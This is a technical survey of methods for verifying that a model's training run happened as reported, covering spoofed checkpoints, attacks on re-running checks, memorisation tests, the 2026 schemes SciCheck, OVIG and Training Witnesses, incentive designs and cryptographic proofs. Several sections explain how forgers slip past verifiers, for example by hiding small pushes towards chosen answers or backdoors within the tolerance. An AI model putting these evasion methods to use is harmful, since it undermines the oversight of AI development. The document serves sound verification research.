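| Interactive proof of Goldwasser and colleagues | poly(S), or proportional to S in Thaler's version for regular circuits | n · poly(d, log S) | Random numbers that the prover cannot predict |
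| Probabilistically checkable proof | poly(T) | polylog(T), plus encoding the input | A written proof that the prover cannot change |
| Kilian's argument | poly(T) | n · polylog(T) | A hash function without findable collisions |
| Micali's argument | poly(T) | n · polylog(T) | A hash function that behaves like a random oracle |
| Multi-prover interactive proof | poly(T) for each prover | n · polylog(T) | Provers who cannot communicate |
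| Refereed delegation by bisection | The run itself, for each of two provers | About log T questions and one step | One honest prover, exact reproducibility and a hash function without findable collisions |

Of the methods that reliably find a single error, only Freivalds' test requires no additional computation from the prover and no additional trust from the verifier, but the prover has to hand over every intermediate matrix. The others require someone to do at least as much computation again as the training took. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, or at least 6.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the example run. A second trainer could repeat the run using 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the verifier would then have to trust that at least one of the trainers was honest.

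## What experiments show about the cost of false transcripts

Experiments can show that a scheme is insecure, but not that it is secure. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the cost of spoofing, while a failed attack sets no limit.

Jia and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues all experimented on small image classifiers. One of these classifiers, ResNet-20, has about 270,000 weights, while the language model in the example run has 100 billion. The measurements are now mostly of historical interest, though some of the attacks would work on a model of any size.

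### The tests of 2021

Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Both runs lasted 200 epochs. They measured error as the distance between two sets of weights, divided by the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step honestly on CIFAR-10, the error was about 0.001.

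They then tried to reverse the training from the final weights, as a thief who had stolen them might. Over 50 reversed steps, the error was 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on CIFAR-100, far above the noise in honest training. On LeNet-5, a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits, reversing the steps also took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training.

These failures do not rule out a better method. Fifty steps are less than 0.1 per cent of a 78,000-step run. Jia and colleagues also chose their numerical solver by comparing three on a model with 22 neurons, and left improvements to later work.

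The verifier also checks the starting weights, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the values in each layer with the distribution the prover claims to have drawn them from. It rejects the start if any layer has a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a truly random start would produce so large a mismatch less than 1 per cent of the time. ResNet-20 failed this test after seven training steps on average, and ResNet-50 after one. At that point both still classified images barely better than chance. The reversed runs also failed, because they did not lead back to weights that looked random.

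Honest provers fail this rule more often than they might seem to. If a network has 20 layers and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing by bad luck, an honest initialisation fails with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A threshold of 0.0005 per layer would reduce this to about 1 per cent. It would weaken the test only a little, because the p-values of trained layers fall almost to zero within a few training steps. The test also doesn't check which weight has which value, but certified seeds solve this problem.

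In the last of the main tests, Jia and colleagues joined two genuine runs, one that began from random weights and one that continued from the stolen model, so only the jump between them was false. The jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, and much longer than any genuine update. A verifier who re-ran the largest update of each epoch, 200 steps in all, therefore always found it, but would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it by re-running 200 random steps.

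### How the claim fell

Jia and colleagues concluded that a spoof takes at least as much work as training. They mentioned a possible exception, in which a thief who knows how many updates the verifier checks per epoch gets round the largest-update rule.

Later in 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues published *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, which broke a different assumption, that a fixed tolerance separates hardware noise from forgery. It is less clear how much computation their attack saves. Fang and colleagues estimate that it takes (43n + 1)k forward passes per segment, where a forward pass is one run of the model on an input, k is the number of steps in the segment and n is the number of rounds of optimisation. Honest training takes about 3k. With a single round, a spoof as long as the owner's transcript would therefore take about 15 times as much computation as training,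 and the attack would save work only if the thief claimed a much shorter run.

Zhang and colleagues also had a parallel version of their attack, which takes 43n + 1 passes for n rounds, however long the segment is. With 100 steps per segment, it needs fewer passes than honest training if six rounds or fewer are enough. Fang and colleagues could reproduce the original attack on CIFAR-100 with 100 steps per segment and a tolerance of 0.1, but not when both values were ten times smaller, so the verifier should choose these values, not the prover.

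Fang and colleagues showed that the same assumption fails however the checkpoints are spaced, using about one forward pass per segment. Their spoof passed even when the verifier re-ran every update with a tolerance of 0.008. A second attack showed that the largest updates don't always represent the rest. It took roughly 1.5 per cent as much computation as training, once batch size is included, and passed when the verifier checked five updates per epoch.

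Some schemes do not require the training data and check only statistical properties of the checkpoints. Chang and colleagues showed that these properties do not always reveal a forgery. They argue that forging a record can be made to cost less than training, but they did not report a measured cost. In the scheme they attacked, the forged record matched the honest one on five of the six properties checked. On the sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, the forged record looked slightly better (0.019 against 0.021). The thief in this experiment had access to more than the scheme's designers had assumed, including all the training data and the owner's random seed.

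### What the cheapest spoofs cost

Fang and colleagues overstate how much compute their attack needs relative to honest training. They count a training step as three forward passes of about N operations each, for a model with N weights. But a pass of N operations covers only one example, and each of their training steps used a batch of 128, so an honest step takes about 3 × 128 = 384 passes. Writing one false checkpoint takes about N operations whatever the batch size.

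| Steps per segment | Cheapest spoof as a share of training, in the published unit | The same with batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.026% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 0.085% | 0.0007% |

Even the right-hand column is probably too high, because image classifiers like these apply each weight at many positions in the image.

For the example language model, producing 1,000 false checkpoints of 100 billion weights each would take about 10¹⁴ operations, or about one 70-billionth of the 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in the whole run, including reinforcement learning. Any forger has to do about this much computation to write the checkpoints. The upper and lower limits on the computation needed to spoof a verifier are therefore nearly equal, and both are negligible, when the verifier's fixed tolerance is more than a thousandth of the distance between unrelated models.

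Lowering the tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because the tolerance can't go below the noise in honest training, which is about 0.001 per step on CIFAR-10. A verifier who allows an error of 0.001 in each of 78,000 steps allows a total error of 78 times the distance between two unrelated models, and a forger only has to cover that distance once.

The attack on the largest-update rule takes more computation, because the forger must do some genuine training. If the verifier re-runs Q segments of k steps in each epoch of S steps, the forger must genuinely run Qk steps per epoch, or about Qk/S of the training. The published formula is correct for k = 1 but underestimates the genuine training needed for longer segments, because an epoch then has only S/k segments. For Q = 5, k = 1 and S = 390, the forger does 1.3 per cent of the training, plus computation equal to another 0.26 per cent for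 the false checkpoints.

Qk/S is also the share of the training that the verifier repeats, so under this rule a spoof takes about as much computation as the check it has to pass, and raising Q increases both by the same amount. Keeping Q secret doesn't help much, because a forger who prepared for 50 checks per epoch instead of five would still do only 13 per cent of the training.

### Tolerances that scale with the update

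Fang and colleagues also proposed a repair. Let g be the reported update, meaning the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, and g′ the update that the verifier gets by re-running the segment. Instead of a fixed tolerance, the verifier requires

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and α is a constant that the verifier chooses. A forger can no longer hide behind tiny updates, because the permitted error shrinks with them.

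In tests with α = 1, the rule rejected both the spoof that took the least compute and the one by Zhang and colleagues. Honest runs passed in all five trials, even with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than usual, the setting most likely to cause false alarms.

Setting α to 1 is still lenient. If g and g′ point the same way, one can be almost twice as long as the other. The angle between them can also be almost 60 degrees, because their difference is the shortest side of the triangle it forms with g and g′, and the angle opposite the shortest side is always below 60 degrees. A smaller α would be stricter, but the verifier would first have to measure how much noise honest provers produce on different hardware.

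Fang and colleagues write that the new rule stops all current and past attacks. But the tolerance alone can't stop the attack on the largest-update rule, because the verifier re-runs only genuine updates, which pass with any reasonable tolerance. The verifier also has to check some of the other updates, as Jia and colleagues had already suggested. A few random checks would be enough, because 385 of the 390 updates in each epoch of that spoof were false, so a single random check would pick a false one about 99 per cent of the time.

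All these attacks were designed for the old rule. Fang and colleagues leave open whether a forger who knows the new rule could get around it using little compute.

### Attempts to steer genuine training

The successful attacks on verification by re-running all produced invalid spoofs. Fang and colleagues also tried to build a valid spoof, but failed to do so for less than the cost of training.

They began by measuring how likely a run is to reach the target by accident. They trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Thirty distances between the final models averaged 71.5, while the weight vectors themselves were about 55.5 long. These two numbers give the cosine of the angle between two models:

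1 − 71.5² / (2 × 55.5²) ≈ 0.17

The models' weight vectors therefore pointed in nearly unrelated directions. For ResNet-50, the distance between the vectors was 58.1 and their length was 44.6, which gives a cosine of about 0.15. Using the owner's seed would not have brought the runs much closer, because of hardware noise.

Fang and colleagues then tried to steer training towards the stolen weights by choosing the order of the genuine data. For each training image, they took one step with that image alone and checked whether the model had moved closer to the target. No image moved it closer, either at the start of training or after 200 epochs. Since a batch update is the average of the updates for its images, they concluded that no batch could move the model closer either.

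This conclusion doesn't quite follow. A step can point slightly towards the target and still end further away, because most of its length goes sideways. If the sideways parts of many steps cancel out, their average can end closer to the target even though no single step did. Ruling out reordering would have required testing the direction of each step, not only the remaining distance to the target.

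Artificial data did no better. Fang and colleagues alternated between adjusting the training images to move the model towards the stolen weights and training the model on those images. The loss for one step often rose when the loss for the other fell, so the model could not both learn its task and approach the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues had earlier tried to design images with search methods that don't use gradients, but these methods needed far more computation than training.

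The most promising attempt let the thief tamper with the training algorithm, which the protocol forbids. The distance to the stolen weights fell steadily but was still well above zero after 200 epochs, as much training as an honest run takes. The experiment does not show what a longer attempt would achieve. A thief would have no reason to train for longer than an honest run takes, but a developer hiding a forbidden run might have one.

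### Different data with the same update

A developer who holds the true transcript might only need to replace one forbidden batch, rather than steer a whole run. It could try to find a harmless batch that gives the same update, which would leave every checkpoint unchanged. Fang and colleagues cite *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) for the possibility that different data lead to the same update.

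Whether a training update can be forged depends largely on whether the verifier allows small errors. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) gave conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same update, and all the checkpoints sampled met these conditions. Earlier methods would have classed the same checkpoints as forgeable because they accepted approximate matches. Suliman and colleagues later found that known data-forging methods produce batches whose gradients are close to the originals, but that a verifier with a tight tolerance could detect the difference.

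Exact matches are probably rare because there are far more possible updates than possible batches. A batch of 128 CIFAR images has 393,216 colour values of 8 bits each, or about 3.1 million bits, while ResNet-20's weights, at 32 bits each, take up about 8.6 million bits. A second batch will therefore hardly ever give exactly the same update as the first unless it contains the same images in another order.

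Fang and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why neither they nor Zhang and colleagues could design a batch that produces a chosen large update. They compare the 3,072 values in one image with the model's 270,000 weights. But the forger can choose all 128 images in the batch, which together have more values than the model has weights. Comparing bits instead still rules out nearly all exact matches for a single step, but over three steps there are more possible sets of images than possible settings of the weights.

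For a language model, the numbers are further apart. If the example run has 1,000 segments, each contains 10 billion tokens, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, while the weights have ten times as many, 1.6 × 10¹² bits. So from a given checkpoint, with fixed settings and exactly reproducible hardware, almost none of the possible next checkpoints can be reached by any text. There are vast numbers of false transcripts of the whole run, as the count for all 10 trillion tokens showed, but few of them can share the true checkpoints.

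A loose tolerance could undo this protection. If the tolerance were so wide that the verifier in effect checked only one bit of each weight, the forger would have to match 10¹¹ bits. The segment's text contains more bits than that, so suitable texts might well exist, though finding one could still be infeasible.

### Choosing between rival records

Chang and colleagues tested a scheme that compares several records of the same model without access to the training data. For each record, the verifier creates a small set of artificial images such that training on them follows the reported checkpoints. It then trains three new models on these images, measures their accuracy on real test images, and accepts the record whose images lead to the highest accuracy. An honest record's checkpoints should contain information about the real training data, so models trained on its artificial images should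 be accurate.

The experiments tested this with three network designs on both CIFAR datasets, comparing each honest transcript with seven forged ones. The table below shows the accuracy for the honest transcript divided by the accuracy for the best forged one, so a value above 1 means that the verifier chose correctly.

| Model and data | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
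| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

A forged record beat the honest one in six of the sixteen settings, but never with the largest set of artificial images. A verifier would have to know in advance how many images are enough, and larger sets take more computation. In most cases, the forgery that came closest was the one most like honest training, in which the thief trains on real data with an added pull towards the stolen weights.

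Chang and colleagues expect the scheme to work better for larger models and harder tasks. The margin grows with network size on CIFAR-100, from 1.17 to 1.41, but not on CIFAR-10, where the smallest network has the widest margin. The forgers used attacks that predate the scheme, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scheme would resist a forger who tried to make the artificial images look convincing. Applying it to a language model would take further work, because the verifier adjusts its artificial images by making small changes to pixel values, and text can't be changed in such small steps.

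## What checking by re-running costs in practice

Re-running a segment takes the verifier about as much computation as it took the prover. In the protocol of Jia and colleagues, the verifier re-runs Q segments of k steps in each of E epochs, so its computation grows in proportion to

E · Q · k · C,

where C is the computation for one training step. For ResNet-20, with 200 epochs and five single-step segments per epoch, the verifier repeats 1,000 of the 78,000 steps, or 1.3 per cent.

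The length of the segments also determines how much the prover has to store. A run of E epochs with S steps each, saved every k steps, needs E · S/k checkpoints. Saving ResNet-20 after every step takes 78,000 checkpoints of about one megabyte each, or 84 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, which takes about 0.2 gigabytes in total, still keeps the noise well below the distance between unrelated models. But each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier that checks one segment per epoch repeats the whole run. To save computation, it has to skip entire epochs, and it may skip a false one.

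The verifier also needs the data for the segments it re-runs. If every example is equally likely to appear in a checked segment, the share of the data set that the prover has to hand over is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ.

In the ResNet-20 example, a verifier who repeats 1.3 per cent of the training still sees 92 per cent of the data. The problem arises only in runs with many epochs. For a language model trained in one pass over its data, E = 1, and the verifier needs only the data for the steps it repeats.

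### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

The table gives the errors that Jia and colleagues measured when they repeated ResNet-20's training on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights, data order and settings. As before, 1 is the distance between two unrelated models.

| How they measured the distance | One step | Full run | Full run with deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all differences | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
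| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Angle between the weight vectors | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |
| Largest single difference | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |

There is plenty of room for a tolerance between an honest prover's error and 1 after one step, but almost none after a full run, at least for the first two measures.

A tight tolerance can reject honest provers, and the risk grows with the number of checks. Suppose an honest segment exceeds the tolerance one time in a thousand. An honest prover then has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of passing 1,000 independent checks. Choi and colleagues suggest re-running a failed segment several times to see whether the reported weights stand out from the verifier's own results. This protects honest provers but takes more computation.

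A loose tolerance lets forgeries through, as a small test in *SciCheck* shows. Its verifier re-runs a segment and divides the error by the distance the weights moved in the re-run. This ratio is 1 if the prover did no training and reported the same weights at both ends. The verifier sets the tolerance by re-running segments of a training run of its own. For an image classifier, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because the chips did not reproduce some operations exactly. In one test, the prover stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the segment passed because its ratio was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. The same check also rejected about 3 per cent of honest runs of this classifier, so its tolerances were sometimes too tight as well.

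Longer segments make the problem worse because more noise builds up and the tolerance has to grow. *OVIG* reports an experiment in which a provider slightly altered each training update, by as much as the verifier's tolerance allowed, to change the model's answers to chosen inputs. The verifier compared weights by their ordinary distance, as in the protocol of Jia and colleagues. The table shows how many of 100 chosen answers the provider changed in a text classifier (BERT-large), a language model with 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B) and an image classifier (ResNet-152).

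| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 13 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 100 | 100 |

The chosen inputs were easy targets because they were the ones on which the model was least sure of its answer. But the provider trained almost normally and hid the push within the permitted error, so it did not have to forge anything that required much computation.

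### Removing the noise

If every honest run gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes, and two provers could settle a dispute by bisection. Standard software does not make runs this repeatable. When Jia and colleagues switched on the deterministic operations of PyTorch, a common training library, the error fell by about 40 per cent on the ordinary distance, but training became much slower and the model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy (last column of the first table). The error did not fall for ResNet-50, probably because most of its noise came from operations that the setting did not cover.

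Two later methods aim to make different types of chips produce exactly the same results. *Verde*, by Arun and colleagues, uses software to fix the order of every addition. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) instead have the trainer record how it rounded its intermediate results, so that a verifier with other hardware can round them the same way.

The record of rounding decisions can become very large. According to *OVIG*, in a job that trained 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, such a record took about 1,150 times as much storage as *OVIG*'s checkpoints, and verification added 4.75 times as much computation. The choice of job favours *OVIG* because its checkpoints contain only the weights being trained, while the rounding record covers the whole model. If the provider had trained all 4 billion weights, the checkpoints would have been about 160 times as large, and the rounding record would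 have been only about seven times the size of the checkpoints.

Of the remedies here, only exact agreement completely removes the room for small pushes. It does not reduce the number of segments the verifier has to re-run. To reduce that number, the verifier needs either a second prover, as in bisection, or a test that takes less computation than re-running.

### Testing what the model has memorised

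Choi and colleagues found such a test in the way language models remember their training data. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than other text, and the advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − L(d, W),

where L(d, W) is the model's loss on d, and the held-out text comes from the same data set but took no part in training. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2. The verifier then looks at how much M changed during a segment:

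ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

This change should be large if d was in segment i, and close to zero otherwise.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, was trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and a checkpoint was saved every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. On average, the model had memorised each segment's data best at the first checkpoint after training on it. The same pattern appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger models. By the end of training, when the learning rate was low, the pattern had faded in the smallest Pythia model but was still visible in the largest.

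To check the reported order of the data, the verifier compares the ΔM of examples from the reported segment with the median ΔM of the whole training set. If the report is false, each example has an even chance of being above the median. If 65 out of 100 examples are above it, the report is probably true, since a false report would produce a count that high less than once in 500 cases.

Another version of the test estimates how much of the reported data the prover skipped in training. The verifier finds a threshold for ΔM such that only a tenth of held-out examples fall below it. Skipped examples behave like held-out text, so about a tenth of them also fall below the threshold, while examples the model trained on rarely do. If a share F of the reported segment falls below the threshold, the prover can have skipped at most about F/0.1 of the segment. For example, if 2 per cent falls below,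 the prover skipped at most about a fifth. In experiments with GPT-2, this bound separated honest segments from segments with even small amounts of missing data, and the verifier had to test only 1 per cent of the examples.

The tests also detected one of the spoofs that take the least compute, in which the forger reports points on a straight line between two checkpoints as further checkpoints. Training did not produce those points, so the model had not memorised the data that supposedly led to them. A verifier can therefore check every segment for false checkpoints instead of a small sample.

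The computation is small because the verifier only has to run the model on the sampled examples, which takes about a third as much as training on them. It needs the loss of each sampled example at two checkpoints, plus two comparison samples of the same size, one from held-out text and one from the rest of the training data. With a 1 per cent sample the total is

4 × 1/3 × 1% ≈ 1.3%

of the training computation. This figure leaves out the segments that the verifier re-runs because they look suspicious, and a few that it re-runs at random. GPT-2's run had only 18 segments, so re-running one of them adds 5.6 per cent. If a run has 1,000 segments, each adds only 0.1 per cent.

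The tests cannot find data that the prover used but did not report, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 50 per cent more data than reported in one segment, and the memorisation test did not detect the extra data. The weights did move further than usual, as they did when 5 per cent more data of a different type (computer code) was added. A verifier can therefore re-run segments with unusually large movements. But a prover who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments may escape both checks, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol would miss copyrighted texts and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). A prover might also hide a large movement by secretly lowering the learning rate.

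A rule against certain training data forbids exactly this kind of addition. The experiment with small pushes in *OVIG* gives an idea of how much a prover could do. The provider changed 86 of the 100 chosen answers of Qwen3-4B with no verifier, and the same number with a version of the memorisation test in place. That version used segments of only ten steps, far shorter than those in the original experiments. Longer segments would not obviously help, though, because a push towards chosen answers does not stop the model from memorising the reported data.

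### Three schemes from 2026

Newer schemes combine re-running with other evidence. They differ widely in the size of the models and in who does the additional work.

| Scheme | What it checks | Largest model tested | Reported extra computation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SciCheck* | Whether a scientist's run followed a plan posted in advance | 0.5 million weights | 150–230% of the run, by the verifier | The verifier follows the protocol, and the prover cannot foresee which segments it will check |
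| *OVIG* | Whether a hired provider trained a model as ordered | 4 billion weights, of which the provider trained 25 million in the cost test | 14.3% of the run, mostly by a committee of verifiers | Most of the committee is honest, someone honest sets the tolerance, and the provider cares only about money |
| *Training Witnesses* | Which data a run used, and whether it had undeclared updates | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time, for the trainer | The trainer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the record |

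In *SciCheck* the verifier first examines statistics of the gradients, which the prover reports at every step, and then re-runs ten random segments of 50 steps. One of the statistics measures how consistently the gradient's entries point the same way:

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²),

where ḡ is the average of the entries and σ their standard deviation. If a cheating prover reverses the sign of a random share s of the entries, η falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Reversing 30 per cent of the signs, for instance, leaves 16 per cent of η, which the verifier easily notices.

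Three statistical detectors could hardly tell honest runs from runs in which the prover stopped training and copied old statistics with a little noise added. Only re-running a false segment exposed the forgery. When the prover had made up 10 per cent of the run, between 31 and 47 per cent of the forgeries passed, depending on the type of model. At 30 per cent made up, 2 to 4 per cent passed, and at 50 per cent none did.

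The statistics also account for most of the computation, because the verifier must train a complete model of its own for comparison. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, whereas the complete check took up to 2.3 times as long as training. Re-running alone was as accurate as the complete check for two of the three types of model, and slightly more accurate for the third. A verifier could drop the statistics and lose little, though it would still need to do some honest training of its own to set the tolerance. The largest of these models is 200,000 times smaller than the example language model, and the tests did not include forgers who design their transcripts to pass re-running.

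The verifier in *OVIG* computes the gradient at both its own final weights and the reported ones, using the same batch of data, and compares the two gradients entry by entry instead of measuring the distance between the weights. It sorts the differences by size and checks them at fixed percentiles against limits taken from honest runs on ten types of graphics processor and tripled for safety. A large change to a few weights shows up at the top percentiles, whereas a single overall distance can hide it.

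With this check, the provider who tried to push the model towards chosen answers failed to change any answer, even with 2,000 steps per segment. Attacking each of 100 training steps typically moved the model about one 70,000th of the way from the original answer to the chosen one. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, the provider would need about 7 million steps to change an answer. The check also caught every provider who dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, computed at lower precision than agreed or altered the input data. Without the safety factor, the check rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest segments. When the verifier applied limits from one data set to another, the check rejected up to 1.1 per cent even with the safety factor.

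These results apply only to the segments the verifier opens. In the cost calculation, a run of a million steps has 500 segments of 2,000 steps, and the committee opens 25 of them. A provider who tampers with one segment therefore has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection.

The reported total cost of 14.3 per cent also looks low. The committee's five members each re-run 5 per cent of the steps, so together they repeat 25 per cent of the training. The total could be 14.3 per cent only if re-running a step took little more than half as long as training it. The same paper also gives the committee's cost in dollars, which corresponds to about 27 per cent of the training time at the hourly price implied by the paper's other figures. A single trusted verifier would need a fifth of that, or a little over 5 per cent.

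*Training Witnesses* gives most of the work to the trainer. At every update, a program on the trainer's computers records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and hashes of the data and the other training state. At random times, it repeats an update and compares the results. The verifier later checks the signed record, which takes little computation.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes only the much smaller product. If the narrow matrix has 100 columns, a trainer who alters a row of weights must change at least 101 of its entries to keep the product the same. Small, targeted changes between updates therefore change the hash, and large ones are easier to catch by repeating updates. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, the trainer needed at most 1.19 times as much time and 1.11 times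 as much memory as in ordinary training.

Hashes work here because the program compares the weights at the end of one update with those at the start of the next on the same machine, so they should be identical. But the trainer controls that machine. The implementation obfuscates the signing program to make its code hard to understand or copy, and *Training Witnesses* treats the program's resistance to forgery as an engineering assumption. This may be adequate for researchers comparing results, but a developer hiding a forbidden run would have much stronger reasons to reverse-engineer the program, and anyone who succeeded could sign any record. The paper also describes a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of obfuscation, but the measured costs are for the obfuscated version, which is faster.

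### Making cheating unprofitable

A verifier who can pay or fine the prover may need very few checks. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) require only that a prover cannot increase its profit by cheating. Their intended setting is a blockchain whose participants train models for a reward instead of solving hash puzzles.

A simple calculation shows why this takes so little checking. Suppose a prover receives a reward R if it passes, honest training costs it C, and the verifier re-runs one random segment. A prover who skips a share f of the training saves f · C but passes with a probability of only 1 − f. Its expected profit is

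(1 − f) · R − (1 − f) · C = (1 − f)(R − C),

which is less than the honest profit of R − C whenever the reward is worth the work. If R is 100 and C is 80, an honest prover earns 20, and one who skips half the training earns 10 on average. One check is enough here, however long the run is.

Zhao and colleagues give a similar guarantee. If provers put down a deposit about as large as the reward, the verifier's computation, as a share of the training computation, falls in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of epochs. Without a deposit, it falls in proportion to (log E)/E. For 200 epochs, these shares are 0.5 and 2.6 per cent, ignoring constant factors. The paper also designs rewards for verifiers, who would otherwise be tempted to approve everything without checking if they expected every prover to be honest.

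Zhao and colleagues write that fixed random seeds replace the tolerance that earlier attacks exploited. Seeds alone cannot do this, since the runs of Jia and colleagues drifted apart even with the same starting weights and data order. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues accept that machines round differently and propose high precision with a very small tolerance, so their scheme still depends on controlling these rounding differences.

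The calculation changes if the prover gains something from cheating besides the saved computation. *OVIG* includes this gain in its formula for the deposit L that a provider has to lose when the committee rejects its work:

L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p) · V] / (p − η₀) − R.

Here C′ is what the dishonest provider spends, p is the chance of detection, V is the provider's private gain from an undetected deviation, and η₀ is the chance that an honest provider fails. When the committee opens 5 per cent of the segments, the paper gives a required deposit of about $493 to deter a provider who would gain about $24, roughly the cost of the training job. If a hidden backdoor were worth $1 million to the provider, with p at 5 per cent and η₀ at 0.5 per cent, the deposit would have to exceed $21 million.

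For a company or a state that wants a forbidden model, V may be a commercial lead or a military advantage, and could be worth billions. The deposit would then have to be tens of billions, or the verifier would have to detect small deviations with near certainty, which brings back the cost that incentives were supposed to avoid. A state may also refuse to pay, or may value the model more than any sum of money. Zhao and colleagues also assume that provers and verifiers act separately. They rely partly on the anonymity of a blockchain to prevent collusion, but a developer under inspection knows who its inspectors are. Incentives suit a market for rented computation, where cheating mostly means doing less work. In arms control or regulation, they can supplement a check, but the check must also work without them.

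### Storage and computation at the scale of a large model

A full checkpoint includes the model's weights and the two running averages that Adam, a common optimiser, keeps for each weight. For the example model, that is 300 billion numbers, or 1.2 terabytes at 32 bits each. A thousand checkpoints take 1.2 petabytes, which a large developer can afford to store. A checkpoint for each of a million steps would take 1.2 exabytes, so it is impractical to divide the whole run into short segments, which have the least noise.

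*SciCheck* describes a method that reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests. After each epoch, the prover commits to that epoch's checkpoints, learns which randomly drawn segments the verifier will check, and deletes the others. The developer of a language model could do the same after every 50 segments, and would then hold about 60 terabytes at a time, plus the chosen segments. The draws must not reveal how many checks remain, because a prover who knows that the last check is over can fabricate the rest of the run. Choosing each segment independently, with a fixed probability, avoids this. Deletion also prevents the verifier from going back to a segment that later evidence makes suspicious.

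Re-running 1 per cent of the example run takes 6.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as Choi and colleagues needed to train GPT-2 from start to finish. On chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of that peak, this takes about 2,000 chip-days, or two days on 1,000 chips. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 per cent is 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same 1,000 chips about a month.

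The verifier can use this 1 per cent to re-run ten of 1,000 segments, which would almost certainly miss a single jump. Or it can use it to run memorisation tests on about 0.75 per cent of the examples in every segment, which should expose the jump but not a modest amount of undeclared data. There are no published results for memorisation tests on the reinforcement-learning part of a run, so the verifier has to re-run segments for that part.

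## Cryptographic proofs of training and what they leave open

A succinct argument is a short cryptographic proof that a program produced a stated result. With one, a verifier could check every step of a training run without re-running any of them. Cryptographers have built such proofs for small models since 2023. The verifier receives commitments to the data and weights, and a proof that training on that data produces those weights. The proofs are usually zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the data or weights except that the claim is true.

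### Turning a training step into equations

A succinct argument works with whole numbers modulo a prime, and its only operations are addition and multiplication. The prover therefore converts every weight to a fixed-point number, by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding the result to a whole number. With a scale of 65,536, for example, 0.25 becomes 16,384 and 0.1 becomes 6,554. Their product, 107,380,736, contains the scale twice, so the prover has to divide it by 65,536. The proof system has no division with rounding, so the prover supplies the quotient and the remainder, and the proof shows that

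107,380,736 = 1,638 × 65,536 + 32,768.

The proof must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 65,535. Otherwise the prover could pick any quotient and choose a remainder to fit.

Most of a training step consists of matrix products. Each layer needs one to compute its outputs and two more in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The sum-check protocol can prove all three. The functions between the layers are harder to prove because they are not made of additions and multiplications. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For each input z, the prover supplies a bit b, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the output is b · z. In the backward pass, a gradient g passes through only where z was positive, so the result is b · g. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a specialized proof for ReLU that covers both passes.

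Smoother functions need lookup tables. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, use them for tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and for softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. The table lists every possible input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. To do this, it first combines each pair into a single number. If the numbers used are a₁, a₂, …, the table entries are t₁, t₂, …, and the prover used entry tⱼ exactly cⱼ times, then

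Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ cⱼ/(X − tⱼ).

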